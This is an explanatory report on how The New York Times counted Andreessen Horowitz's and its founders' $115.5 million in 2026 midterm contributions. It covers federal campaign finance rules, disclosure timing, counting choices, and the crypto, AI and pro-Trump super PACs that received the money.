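# The New York Times tally of Andreessen Horowitz's $115.5 million in 2026 midterm contributions

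## What do US campaign finance records show about a large donor?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the firm and its two founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given over $115.5 million toward that year's midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term. The newspaper used reports that political committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects and publishes federal campaign finance records. Reading these reports correctly takes some knowledge of the rules that determine which gifts appear and how long they take to show up.

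### The firm

Andreessen and Horowitz founded a16z, a venture capital firm, in 2009. Such firms raise money from outside investors, buy stakes in young companies, and profit if those companies later sell for more or list on a stock exchange. The firm had over $100 billion under management as of April 30, 2026, according to *Who We Are*, a profile on its website. Most money that venture firms manage belongs to their investors, so this figure measures the firm's size, not what it could spend on politics. The firm is large for its industry. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) compares its January 2026 fundraising round with the $66.1 billion that all US venture firms raised for new funds in 2025.

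Horowitz (2026) called AI and crypto the "key architectures of the future" when announcing that round in *Why Are We Here?*, and the firm has invested heavily in both. Its crypto arm has raised $9.8 billion since 2018, including a $2.2 billion fund that closed in May 2026, as Weiss (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*. That arm has backed Anchorage Digital, which holds digital assets for clients, the exchange Uniswap and the prediction market Kalshi. The wider firm invested in Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange. *The Power Brokers*, a guest article in a16z's newsletter, lists OpenAI, xAI, Databricks and SSI among the firm's AI investments. In August 2026 a16z added a $1.1 billion fund for AI hardware, such as chips, memory and networking.

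### Who can receive the money, and how much

Federal law tightly caps some political contributions and leaves others unlimited, depending on who receives the money. The dollar limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) and apply to individual donors.

| Recipient | What it does | Most that one person may give |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate committee | Runs one candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election |
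| Ordinary PAC (political action committee) | Gives to candidates and other committees | $5,000 per year |
| State, district and local party committees | Support a party within a state | $10,000 per year, combined |
| National party committee | Supports a party across the country | $44,300 per year, plus $132,900 per year for each special account |
| Joint fundraising committee | Raises money for several committees at once | The sum of the participants' limits |
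| Super PAC | Spends independently for or against candidates | No limit |
| 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Promotes causes, and may do some election work | No limit |

The candidate limit applies separately to the primary and general elections, so a donor can give each candidate up to $7,000 for the whole cycle, according to Inside Political Law (2025). The special party accounts pay for presidential nominating conventions, recounts and other legal proceedings, and headquarters buildings. The candidate limits run from November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026, according to Political Law Briefing (2025), while the other limits follow the calendar years 2025 and 2026.

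A donor can write one very large check to a joint fundraising committee, but contribution limits still apply. The participants agree in advance on a formula for dividing the money, and a donor may give no more than the total they could have given to each participant separately, as the FEC explained in *Contributions to Joint Fundraisers* (2016). For example, a donor can give $51,300 in a year to a joint effort by a candidate and one national party committee, made up of $7,000 for the candidate's two elections and $44,300 for the party's main account. The participating committees then report their shares to the FEC, so anyone adding up a donor's gifts must avoid counting both the original check and the shares.

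In practice, a total as large as $115.5 million has to consist almost entirely of gifts to committees that can accept unlimited contributions. Each major party has a national committee and separate campaign committees for the Senate and the House. Each of the three has its own limits, and between them they may keep seven special accounts. A person who gave the maximum to one party's national committees would give $1,063,200 a year, or about $2.1 million over two years. Giving $7,000 to a candidate in every one of the 435 House districts would add roughly $3 million. The combined total of about $5.1 million is still a small fraction of $115.5 million.

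Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures, which is spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates, according to the FEC's summary of the case. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, contributions to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt either. It struck down the limits on individual contributions to such groups, which had been $5,000 a year.

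In July 2010, the FEC issued *AO 2010-11*, an advisory opinion telling a committee named Commonsense Ten that it could accept unlimited money from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees, as long as it made only independent expenditures. The committee had promised to refuse money from foreign nationals and federal contractors, among others.

Both courts left disclosure requirements in place. The *SpeechNow* judges held that the group still had to register and file reports because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate (FEC, 2010). A super PAC may therefore take $50 million from one person, but it has to report that person's name. Newspapers depend largely on these reports to add up a donor's contributions.

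Nonprofits that operate under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can also accept gifts of any size, but they generally need not name their donors publicly, so this "dark money" is missing from the Times tally. A nonprofit may also give to a super PAC, or set one up, as the FEC allowed in *AO 2010-09* (2010). The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that super PACs must report their donors, but that the original source of the money may stay hidden.

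### One gift, from payment to publication

If a donor wires $10 million to a super PAC on January 10, 2026, the super PAC's treasurer must include the gift in the committee's next regular report to the FEC, with the donor's name, the date and the amount. The donor does not file anything with the FEC.

How soon the public sees a contribution depends on the committee's reporting schedule. In an election year, PACs and super PACs report either monthly or quarterly. A monthly filer that receives a gift on January 10 must disclose it by February 20, 41 days later, in a report covering contributions through January 31. A quarterly filer has until April 15, 95 days after the gift, to file a report covering contributions through March 31. A PAC may change its schedule once a year if it first notifies the FEC in writing, according to the FEC's *April reporting reminder (2026)*.

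Disclosure could take even longer in 2025, when there was no general election for Congress and many committees reported only twice. A super PAC on that schedule that received a check in early July did not have to disclose it until January 31, 2026, almost seven months later.

A committee that raises or spends more than $50,000 in a calendar year must file electronically, and the FEC must receive the report by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on the day of the deadline. Late filers risk a fine. A gift to a large super PAC should therefore generally be visible by the deadline for the report that covers it.

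The super PAC reports how it spends the $10 million separately, and often much later. Federal law distinguishes a contribution, which is a gift, loan or anything else of value given to influence a federal election, from an expenditure, which is a purchase or payment made for the same purpose. The FEC requires political committees to disclose both. If the super PAC buys $2 million of television advertising in March, the records will show a contribution of $10 million and an expenditure of $2 million. Adding them to get $12 million would count the advertising money twice, because it came out of the contribution. The other $8 million may still be in the bank.

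Readers usually cannot trace a particular donor's money to a particular advertisement. When several donors have paid into the same account, the records list each donor's contributions and the committee's purchases but do not link the two. Donor rankings are based on contributions, while news stories about how much a super PAC "spent" on a race usually report expenditures, so the figures may not match.

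The public can learn within two days that a super PAC has paid for advertisements against a candidate, and then wait weeks or months to learn who gave the money. A super PAC has to file a special report within 48 hours once its independent expenditures in a given election reach $10,000. In the last 20 days before the vote, it has to file within 24 hours once they reach $1,000, according to *When Are the FEC Filing Deadlines?*, a guide from ISPolitical, a company that serves political committees.

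### What was public in mid-May 2026

The main deadlines for the 2026 campaign, from the FEC's quarterly and monthly schedules, show how far behind the records run.

| Report | Covers gifts through | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end 2025 | December 31, 2025 | January 31, 2026 |
| April quarterly | March 31, 2026 | April 15, 2026 |
| April monthly | March 31, 2026 | April 20, 2026 |
| May monthly | April 30, 2026 | May 20, 2026 |
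| July quarterly | June 30, 2026 | July 15, 2026 |
| October quarterly | September 30, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
| Pre-general | October 14, 2026 | October 22, 2026 |
| Post-general | November 23, 2026 | December 3, 2026 |

In mid-May, the latest regular reports were the monthly and quarterly reports filed in April, which covered contributions only through March 31. Monthly filers did not have to disclose their April gifts until May 20, according to the FEC's *May Monthly Report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*, and quarterly filers had until July 15. However, a quarterly filer that takes part in a primary or special election may owe extra reports before and after it, so some April gifts could have been disclosed earlier.

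Apart from those extra reports, a count from mid-May 2026 covers giving only through the end of March. This affects any ranking, because a donor who gave $30 million on April 1 instead of March 31 might get no credit for it for several weeks, or for three and a half months if the recipient reported quarterly.

The same delay occurs at the end of the campaign. The pre-general report covered contributions through October 14. A super PAC that received a large gift on October 15 could spend it before the November 3 election without naming the donor in a regular report until December 3.

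## What did The New York Times report, and how did it count?

The New York Times published "Andreessen Horowitz Is Spending on Politics Like No Other" in mid-May 2026. A Hacker News thread about the article, copied on NHacker Next, dates from about May 13. The article's summary line quoted Andreessen's 2000 remark about money in politics, "you haven't seen anything yet," and called his firm "the biggest known spender on this campaign cycle." *Andreessen Horowitz Becomes Top Political Spender in Midterm Cycle with $115.5 Million*, a short summary posted on the news reader Feedbagel by the user 01-_-, reproduces the line. The firm and its founders contributed over $115.5 million, which put them ahead of the investors George Soros and Jeff Yass and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

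Common Dreams, a progressive news site, published the longest quotation from the article, two paragraphs on where the money went. This report's details of the May count come from that passage and from other outlets' accounts of the article. About 95% of the money went to three super PACs or super PAC networks: Fairshake, which promotes the cryptocurrency industry; Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favor lighter AI regulation; and MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump.

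"Spender" is imprecise because the Times added up contributions, which the recipients had not necessarily spent. Fairshake and its affiliates still had more than $193 million in cash in January 2026, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). "Known" is the more important qualifier, because other large donors can hide their contributions through dark money groups.

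The total was about 83% higher than the roughly $63 million that the firm and its founders gave for the 2024 elections, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the firm, gives the same 2024 figure but describes the new total as double the old one. The 2024 figure covers a full election cycle, while the May figure covers slightly less than 17 months of an unfinished one.

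Most of the $63 million went to crypto super PACs. By the end of May 2024, a16z had given $44 million to Fairshake, about a quarter of what the super PAC raised for that election. The firm said it had given $47 million to Fairshake and its affiliates combined.

### The firm and both founders are one donor

The Times added together gifts from the firm, Andreessen and Horowitz. The Latin Times described the total as disclosed federal contributions by the firm and its co-founders. The New York Times grouped them the same way in its late-August list of the 20 biggest midterm donors. RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), a repost of that list, has a single entry for the two founders "along with the firm itself." The Times said it had combined some donors because of "close familial or business relationships." It also combined George Soros with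 his son Alex, and the married industrialists Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein. Musk and Yass have individual entries.

The news agency AFP adopted the method for its own count in October 2026, published by Hürriyet Daily News as *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*. AFP treated a business and its leaders as one contributor, and did the same for business partners and spouses "where relevant." It therefore added Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong's gifts to the company's, and combined those of the crypto firm Ripple Labs and its co-founder Chris Larsen.

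One argument for grouping is that Andreessen and Horowitz give through the firm for some purposes and in their own names for others. When they decided to back Trump in July 2024, a person familiar with their plans told Fortune (2024) that the money would come from the two men personally, not from a16z. A ranking that listed the firm and each founder separately would split their giving across three entries. Any donor with several companies could then rank lower just by splitting contributions among them.

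A second argument is that the records do not always clearly separate the firm from its owners. When a company like a16z gives to a super PAC, the FEC's data may also contain "memo items," extra lines that show who owns the company. In a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, the firm complained that databases were displaying these lines as additional gifts from its founders, and said that neither founder had personally given to Fairshake as of August 2024.

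The firm's gift of $25 million in May 2024 shows how this can mislead. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a page from a website that tracks the industry's political money, lists it as two gifts of $12.5 million on May 30, one from each founder. The tracker's total for the firm, $44 million, is correct, but every dollar is credited to Andreessen or Horowitz. Someone who added the firm's $25 million to the founders' two gifts would get $50 million, twice the real amount. The same mistake across the whole 2024 cycle would turn $44 million into $88 million.

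Grouping removes the problem of attribution, since the money ends up in the same total whichever name is on it. The total must still exclude memo items to avoid double counting, and The Times appears to have excluded them for Fairshake. It reported that a16z had given the network $47.5 million since Election Day 2024, which matches two gifts described elsewhere, one of over $23 million in November 2024 and a later one of $24 million that Axios reported.

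A search for three names may also miss some contributions. The Times reported that a trust linked to Andreessen gave nearly $900,000 to the Republican National Committee in March 2026. Anyone repeating the count would have to search for trusts and other entities connected to the founders, as well as the firm's legal name, AH Capital Management.

The $115.5 million total combines gifts from the firm and its co-founders, so it does not show who gave what. In the passage that Common Dreams quoted, the Times named the firm as the source of the gifts to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which come to $97.5 million, or 84% of the total. The remaining $18 million includes $12 million to MAGA Inc., which the Times attributed to the firm and its co-founders together.

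### Only disclosed federal contributions count

The Times used FEC records, so its total excludes dark money and gifts to state campaigns that file only with state authorities.

The newspaper's final list before the November election came with a fuller description of the rules. *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026*, an unofficial Spanish-language summary by the newsletter Periodismo Digital, credits that list to the Times reporters Matt Zdun and Theodore Schleifer. According to the summary, they excluded personal loans and state committees not registered with the FEC, and they combined affiliated organizations, as well as married couples and business partners who gave together. The May count probably followed the same rules, because its grouping closely matches.

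The latest gifts in the quoted passage, including $6 million to MAGA Inc., are from March 2026. This fits the March 31 cutoff of the regular reports available in mid-May.

The final list assigned donors a party label if they had given at least $10 million to committees affiliated with that party. The August list marks Andreessen and Horowitz as Republican, and their $12 million for MAGA Inc. would be enough to meet that threshold. The label reflects a minority of their total, because most of the money went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which support candidates of both parties.

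### The count begins just after Election Day 2024

The Times started counting about eight weeks before the FEC's 2026 cycle began on January 1, 2025. AFP, which used the Times's method, gave the first day as November 6, 2024, the day after the presidential election. The Spanish summary gives November 5. Either start date includes the largest early gift, over $23 million from a16z to crypto super PACs, which Coinlive dates to November 6.

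This gift makes up about a fifth of the "2026" total and almost half of what the firm had given to the Fairshake network by May. The starting date also greatly affects the apparent growth since the previous cycle. The $63 million baseline cannot include the November gift, because the $44 million that Fairshake had already received from a16z and the new $23 million total $67 million. Under the FEC's calendar, the gift would move from the 2026 total to the 2024 one.

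| | Count starting after Election Day | Count by the FEC's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | About $63 million | About $86 million |
| 2026 cycle, through March 2026 | $115.5 million | About $92 million |
| Increase | About 83% | About 7% |

The right-hand column is a rough estimate that moves only this one gift, but it shows that the claim that giving nearly doubled depends heavily on where one cycle ends and the next begins. Under either method, the firm and its founders had given more by March 2026 than in the whole previous cycle, but the difference is small under the FEC's calendar.

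The case for the Times's choice is that money given after an election can usually fund only the next one. A16z crypto's *A long-term view of crypto policy* announced that the firm was giving the money "for the 2026 midterm election cycle," whatever happened in 2024. Starting the count on January 1 would assign the gift to the 2024 election, which was already over when the money arrived.

Fairshake's accounts support this reading. A committee can use late donations to pay off campaign debts, but Fairshake had no need to. ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings* lists the totals from the super PAC's December 5, 2024, report. Fairshake took in $23,000,313 during the reporting period that ended on November 25, spent about $508,000, and finished with $54.3 million in cash. It must therefore have started the period with almost $32 million, far more than it spent. The page does not name the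 donors, but the receipts closely match the gift that a16z had announced.

One argument against counting the November gift toward the 2026 midterms is that official records place Fairshake's report of it in the 2024 cycle. A reader who downloads the FEC's data for 2025 and 2026 will not find the gift and will get a total more than $20 million lower than the newspaper's. The FEC's calendar also gives researchers a fixed period that they can apply to any donor in any cycle.

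The choice could affect the ranking too, because the gift is larger than the $12.6 million gap between a16z's group and Soros. But using the FEC's calendar would also exclude any money that other donors gave in late 2024.

The timing of the gift shows how arbitrary any cutoff can be. Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported the pledge on November 4, the day before the election. If a16z had transferred the money that day, the Times would not have counted it, even though the gift's purpose would have been the same.

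The Times's starting date is better for measuring how much the firm and its founders put toward the midterms, since both the firm's statement and Fairshake's bank balance link the gift to 2026. The FEC's calendar is better for checking the figure against official totals. Either works for comparing cycles, as long as the same rule is used for each cycle.

### Errors in later coverage

Some outlets that repeated the story changed the figure or misdescribed the donor. The largest error is in a summary on AI Directory, a website that lists AI tools. It cites the Times but gives the total as more than $150 million as of mid-May. The Latin Times, Coinlive, Common Dreams and Engadget reported about $115 million from the same article. The higher number may be a slip from 115 to 150, since the summary has no breakdown to support it.

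AI Directory also names "Tech Freedom PAC" as a major recipient. The passage that Common Dreams quoted does not mention any such group. After the gifts to Fairshake, Leading the Future, MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee, only about $5 million of the $115.5 million remains for all other recipients combined, so another major recipient is unlikely. AFP's breakdown in October named the same three super PACs as the Times had in May.

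A more common mistake is to credit the whole $115.5 million to the firm, which gave most of it, when the total also includes its founders' gifts. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* attributes the full amount to "the investment firm," though it later mentions gifts from the co-founders. Morrow and Mascorro went further, telling viewers in a video for the media organization More Perfect Union that the new political powerhouse "isn't even a person, it's a company."

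The Times's wording probably encouraged this reading, since the headline and summary line of the May article refer to the firm, while the August list puts the founders' names first. A reader who saw only the two headings could easily think the donors were different, although the people and the money were the same.

The Feedbagel summary makes a smaller error in describing the firm's giving as focused on AI-related causes. Fairshake received $47.5 million, almost as much as the $50 million that went to Leading the Future.

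## Which committees received the money?

About $110.4 million of the $115.5 million went to four recipients in seven rounds of giving. The total for each recipient comes from the Times passage that Common Dreams quoted. Coverage of the committees' filings supplies most of the dates and shows how the founders split the money.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Named giver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake and affiliates | Over $23 million | November 6, 2024 | The firm |
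| Fairshake and affiliates | About $24 million | Probably December 2025 | The firm |
| Leading the Future | $25 million | 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz, $12.5 million each |
| Leading the Future | $25 million | January to March 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz together |
| MAGA Inc. | $6 million | First half of 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz, $3 million each |
| MAGA Inc. | $6 million | March 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz, $3 million each |
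| Republican National Committee | Nearly $900,000 | March 2026 | A trust linked to Andreessen |
| All other recipients | About $5.1 million | Various | The firm and its founders |
| Total | Over $115.5 million | | |

The Times attributed $50 million in contributions to Leading the Future to the firm, while reports on the super PAC's filings attribute the same money to the firm's two founders. Each founder gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Together they then gave another $25 million, which became public in a filing released on April 15, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). AI Directory's *Crypto AI PACs Raise $250 Million Ahead of US Midterms* dates the second round to February, though the same site misstated the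 Times total.

The date of the second Fairshake gift is less certain. Ithildin's *Marc Andreessen*, an online profile, cites FEC records of an $11.9 million contribution to Fairshake under Andreessen's name in December 2025. An equal amount under Horowitz's name would bring the total to $23.8 million, close to the $24 million that Axios reported in January. Follow the Crypto also lists a $100,000 gift from the firm to a Republican-leaning crypto committee, dated December 10, 2025.

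The AI and crypto committees received almost equal amounts in the Times tally, but only because the Times began counting just after Election Day 2024. From January 2025 through March 2026, the AI committee Leading the Future received $50 million, about twice the $24 million that went to the crypto committee Fairshake.

### Fairshake

Fairshake is a network of three super PACs. The main committee, also called Fairshake, raises nearly all the money. Defend American Jobs supports Republicans and Protect Progress supports Democrats, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes corporate influence in government. The network spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in the 2024 cycle, its first, according to Duong's study for Americans for Financial Reform, *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (2026).

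Three companies provide almost all of Fairshake's new money. The main committee raised $106.2 million from January 2025 through March 2026, by Duong's count. Ripple gave the network $48.5 million and Coinbase gave $33 million, according to *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026), a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The $24 million from a16z brings the three companies' total to $105.5 million and equals a little under a quarter of what Fairshake raised in those 15 months.

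Molly White, who built the Follow the Crypto tracker, puts Coinbase's contributions higher, at $56 million, in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026). The extra $23 million may be late-2024 money, since Coinbase announced a $25 million commitment to Fairshake shortly before a16z made its own pledge that November, as Bloomberg reported. White also found that Fairshake began the midterm campaign with $64 million left from its 2024 fundraising.

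Josh Vlasto is Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, and Public Citizen describes him as one of the group's leaders. He is a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats.

Fairshake says it wants candidates who will help make the United States "home to innovators building the next generation of the internet," as quoted in the Latin Times. In practice, it wants them to support laws that the crypto industry favors. The two most important bills in 2025 were the GENIUS Act, on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar), and the CLARITY Act, on crypto market regulation. White noted that two Florida Republicans whom the network helped elect that year voted for both bills.

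The network does not choose candidates by party. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was skeptical of crypto. It also spent over $10 million to support Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, for the Senate in Michigan. Her Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had sought the crypto industry's support and complained about not getting it.

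Fairshake lost some donors over its bipartisan approach, but Andreessen Horowitz stayed. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million for the 2024 elections. By early 2026 they had given it nothing for the midterms and had put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, a super PAC for crypto supporters allied with Trump. The exchange Kraken also switched, giving $1 million to the new group.

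### Leading the Future

Leading the Future became public in August 2025 as a political network for the AI industry. The Times reported that a16z helped found it. Public Citizen, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, also helped start it. Early supporters included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, 2025).

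Vlasto runs the group with Zac Moffatt, who was digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Moffatt is also chief executive of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. In January 2025, a16z hired Josh Arnold, a Targeted Victory executive, for its government affairs team, according to the Revolving Door Project.

#### Two sets of donors

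Despite its list of supporters, Leading the Future got almost all its money from two sources. By the end of March 2026, the main committee had raised $75.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave $50 million of this, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million, leaving about $100,000 from everyone else. Other supporters may have given to its two affiliates, but those had raised only another $750,000 between them.

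The filings also show less money than the launch publicity suggested. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), a report for the investigative news site Sludge, said in its subtitle that the group had already "amassed $100 million." The super PAC and its affiliates disclosed $50.8 million for all of 2025. The $100 million probably included pledges, which do not appear in FEC reports until the money arrives.

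#### What the group wants

At its launch, Leading the Future said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation," help China take the lead in AI, or delay the technology's benefits. It would also oppose politicians who support such policies. Vlasto and Moffatt objected in particular to a "patchwork of regulation," meaning different AI rules in different states.

Leading the Future's largest donors had already tried to get Congress to block state AI rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that a16z and OpenAI supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which passed the House in 2025 as part of a larger bill. The Senate removed it after objections from both parties. Leading the Future gives a16z a way to influence who votes on the next such proposal. The group also works in state politics and said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

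On its website, the group describes its purpose as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates." It asks candidates for support on one issue and accepts those who disagree with its donors about much else. In May 2026 it was endorsing Democrats in primaries to build support in both parties, according to Axios reporting cited by the Latin Times.

#### A copy of Fairshake

Leading the Future took much of its structure from Fairshake. Both networks raise money in a main committee and transfer some of it to affiliates for each party. American Mission is Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, and Think Big is its Democratic one.

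| | Fairshake | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Cryptocurrency | AI |
| Republican affiliate | Defend American Jobs | American Mission |
| Democratic affiliate | Protect Progress | Think Big |
| Largest donors, January 2025 to March 2026 | Ripple, Coinbase, a16z | a16z and its founders, the Brockmans |
| Vlasto's role | Spokesman and strategist | Co-leader |

The affiliates let one group of donors take part in both parties' primaries. A Republican voter who sees an American Mission advertisement does not see the name of the committee that also finances Democrats. Duong observed that the Republican affiliates have patriotic names, while the Democratic ones are more abstract.

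Both networks spend heavily in primaries, usually in the party likely to win the seat. Many districts reliably elect the same party, so the primary often decides who goes to Congress. Duong found that the networks also often support candidates who were already likely to win. This gives the networks a good record and a connection to future members of Congress, but it makes their influence hard to measure.

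Large reserves are also part of the method. White argues that the crypto industry rewards politicians who cooperate and threatens those who don't with well-funded opponents. The threat can work even if the super PAC never spends in a race, because a politician can look up how much money it has. Duong says both networks often advertise their reserves to the press.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) concluded that AI donors were "closely tracking" the crypto industry's election model. The organization, which favors stricter campaign finance laws, counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-linked super PACs and dark money groups. That total includes money from Anthropic, an AI company that has promised $20 million to a group supporting lawmakers who favor regulating AI.

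Astral Codex Ten's essay *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* credits Andreessen personally with the approach. Citing Silicon Valley political consultants, it says the 2024 attempt to gain influence over politicians "basically worked" and describes 2026 as the second attempt. But Ripple and Coinbase gave Fairshake more than a16z did after January 2025. The firm matters much more to Leading the Future, where it and its founders provided two thirds of the money.

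### MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee

Trump's allies launched MAGA Inc. in 2022 to help Trump-endorsed candidates in that year's midterms. It became the largest super PAC supporting Trump in 2024 and ultimately raised $410 million, according to Public Citizen. Trump cannot run for president again, but the group had raised another $342 million by the end of March 2026.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave MAGA Inc. $3 million in the first half of 2025, according to NBC News' *Trump's super PAC raises a massive $177 million, bolstering his political influence*. They each gave another $3 million in March 2026, according to Coinlive. Their combined $12 million is about 3.5% of what MAGA Inc. had raised for the midterm cycle, so losing them would hardly affect the group. Leading the Future would lose most of its income without them.

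Many donors gave MAGA Inc. more than the two founders did:

| Donor | Amount to MAGA Inc. |
|---|---|
| Foris DAX, which operates the exchange Crypto.com | $35 million |
| Diane Hendricks, a longtime Republican donor | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million |
| Jeff Yass | $16 million |
| Andreessen and Horowitz together | $12 million |
| Konstantin Sokolov, a private equity investor | $11 million |
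| Elon Musk | $5 million |

These are selected donors, and most of the figures come from Public Citizen. Sokolov's figure comes from *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (Singh, 2026). Together, the Brockmans gave $25 million to the pro-Trump MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC. Andreessen and Horowitz gave more than four times as much to Leading the Future as to MAGA Inc.

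The founders' March gifts stood out more in that month's report. MAGA Inc. raised $35.6 million in March from only eight donors, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Hendricks gave $25 million of that, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave more than half of the rest.

In a statement published by KRDO (2026), a MAGA Inc. spokesperson said the group would help candidates who support Trump's "America First agenda" on the border, crime, the economy and the cost of living. Crypto and AI were not on that list. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in February 2026 that the group had no public plan for its money. At that point, MAGA Inc. had spent only $1.7 million, on a special election for a House seat in Tennessee.

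The gift to the Republican National Committee (RNC) was much smaller, but it exceeds the federal limit for one person, which is $443,000 a year across the RNC's main account and three special accounts. Two people giving the maximum would reach $886,000, which fits the Times's description of nearly $900,000. The trust may therefore have given on behalf of two people, though the quoted passage links it only to Andreessen.

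### The last $5 million

The remaining $5.1 million or so is harder to trace. The best public guide is Follow the Crypto, which lists many of the firm's smaller gifts by recipient. Its totals include gifts from other a16z partners and employees whom the Times did not count, such as Chris Dixon, who founded the firm's crypto arm. For example, they include general partner Alex Rampell's $250,000 gift to the United Democracy Project, a super PAC that supports Israel, which should not be part of the $115.5 million.

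The tracker's lists from April 5 and April 21, 2026, show what the mid-April filings added. These were the largest party-linked recipients outside the three big super PACs.

| Recipient | Party | Listed on April 5 | Listed on April 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund (SLF PAC) | Republican | $250,000 | $1,750,000 |
| National Republican Senatorial Committee | Republican | $479,534 | $479,534 |
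| Grow the Majority | Republican | $134,967 | $299,967 |
| Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee | Democratic | $188,600 | $188,600 |
| National Republican Congressional Committee | Republican | $167,950 | $167,950 |
| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Republican National Committee | Republican | $123,900 | $123,900 |

The Senate Leadership Fund and the Congressional Leadership Fund are the main super PACs for Senate and House Republicans. Grow the Majority is a joint fundraising committee for House Republicans, and some of its money may appear again under the committees that share it. The tracker's RNC figure is far below $900,000, probably because the April 21 list did not yet include the trust's gift.

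The sources disagree about the Congressional Leadership Fund. Follow the Crypto lists $150,000, while Public Citizen lists $1.65 million from the firm, a difference of $1.5 million. The Senate Leadership Fund's total also rose by $1.5 million in April. The simplest explanation is that the House and Senate super PACs each received a $1.5 million gift, and Follow the Crypto had not yet recorded the House gift on April 21. Public Citizen lists no gift from the firm to the Senate group, but it counted only corporate donations, so it would have left out any personal donations from the founders. Alternatively, one source may have assigned a single $1.5 million gift to the wrong committee.

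The two Republican super PACs received $3.4 million if there were two gifts, about two thirds of the unexplained $5.1 million, or $1.9 million if there was only one. The other party-linked committees in the table received nearly $1.3 million, and the many smaller gifts to candidates and politicians' own committees total roughly $2 million.

With two $1.5 million gifts, the total for the tracker's recipients would be about $6.7 million. That is more than the missing $5.1 million, which is expected because the tracker includes other partners' gifts and may count some joint fundraising money twice. There is no sign of another major recipient, but these sources don't show exactly how much of the $5.1 million each committee received.

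#### Gifts to candidates

Most of the founders' gifts to individual candidates were at or near the $7,000 limit for the cycle. The recipients included party leaders and members of committees that oversee finance and technology.

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $7,000 to several Republicans:

- House Speaker Mike Johnson of Louisiana
- Tom Emmer of Minnesota, the House Republican whip, who counts and secures the party's votes
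- French Hill of Arkansas, chair of the House Financial Services Committee
- Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas

Horowitz also gave $7,000 each to several Democrats, including House Democratic whip Katherine Clark of Massachusetts, Pete Aguilar of California, Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, Ritchie Torres of New York and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was running for the Senate in Illinois. Dixon often gave to the same candidates.

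The two founders' giving differed slightly. For Aguilar, Auchincloss and Krishnamoorthi, the tracker's itemized gifts add up to the full total, and none came from Andreessen. The published list is incomplete for some other Democrats, so he may have given to some of them.

The firm's partners also gave to leadership PACs, which politicians use to support their colleagues. Horowitz gave $10,000 to a PAC run by Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat. Both founders gave $10,000 to Republican senator John Barrasso's PAC.

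The recipients of these gifts did not always agree with the donors. Horowitz gave $7,000 in May 2025 to Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley. A year later, after Andreessen praised AI "bots" on a podcast for never filing complaints with human resources, Khanna called for the government to "tax agentic AI more than workers," as Common Dreams reported.

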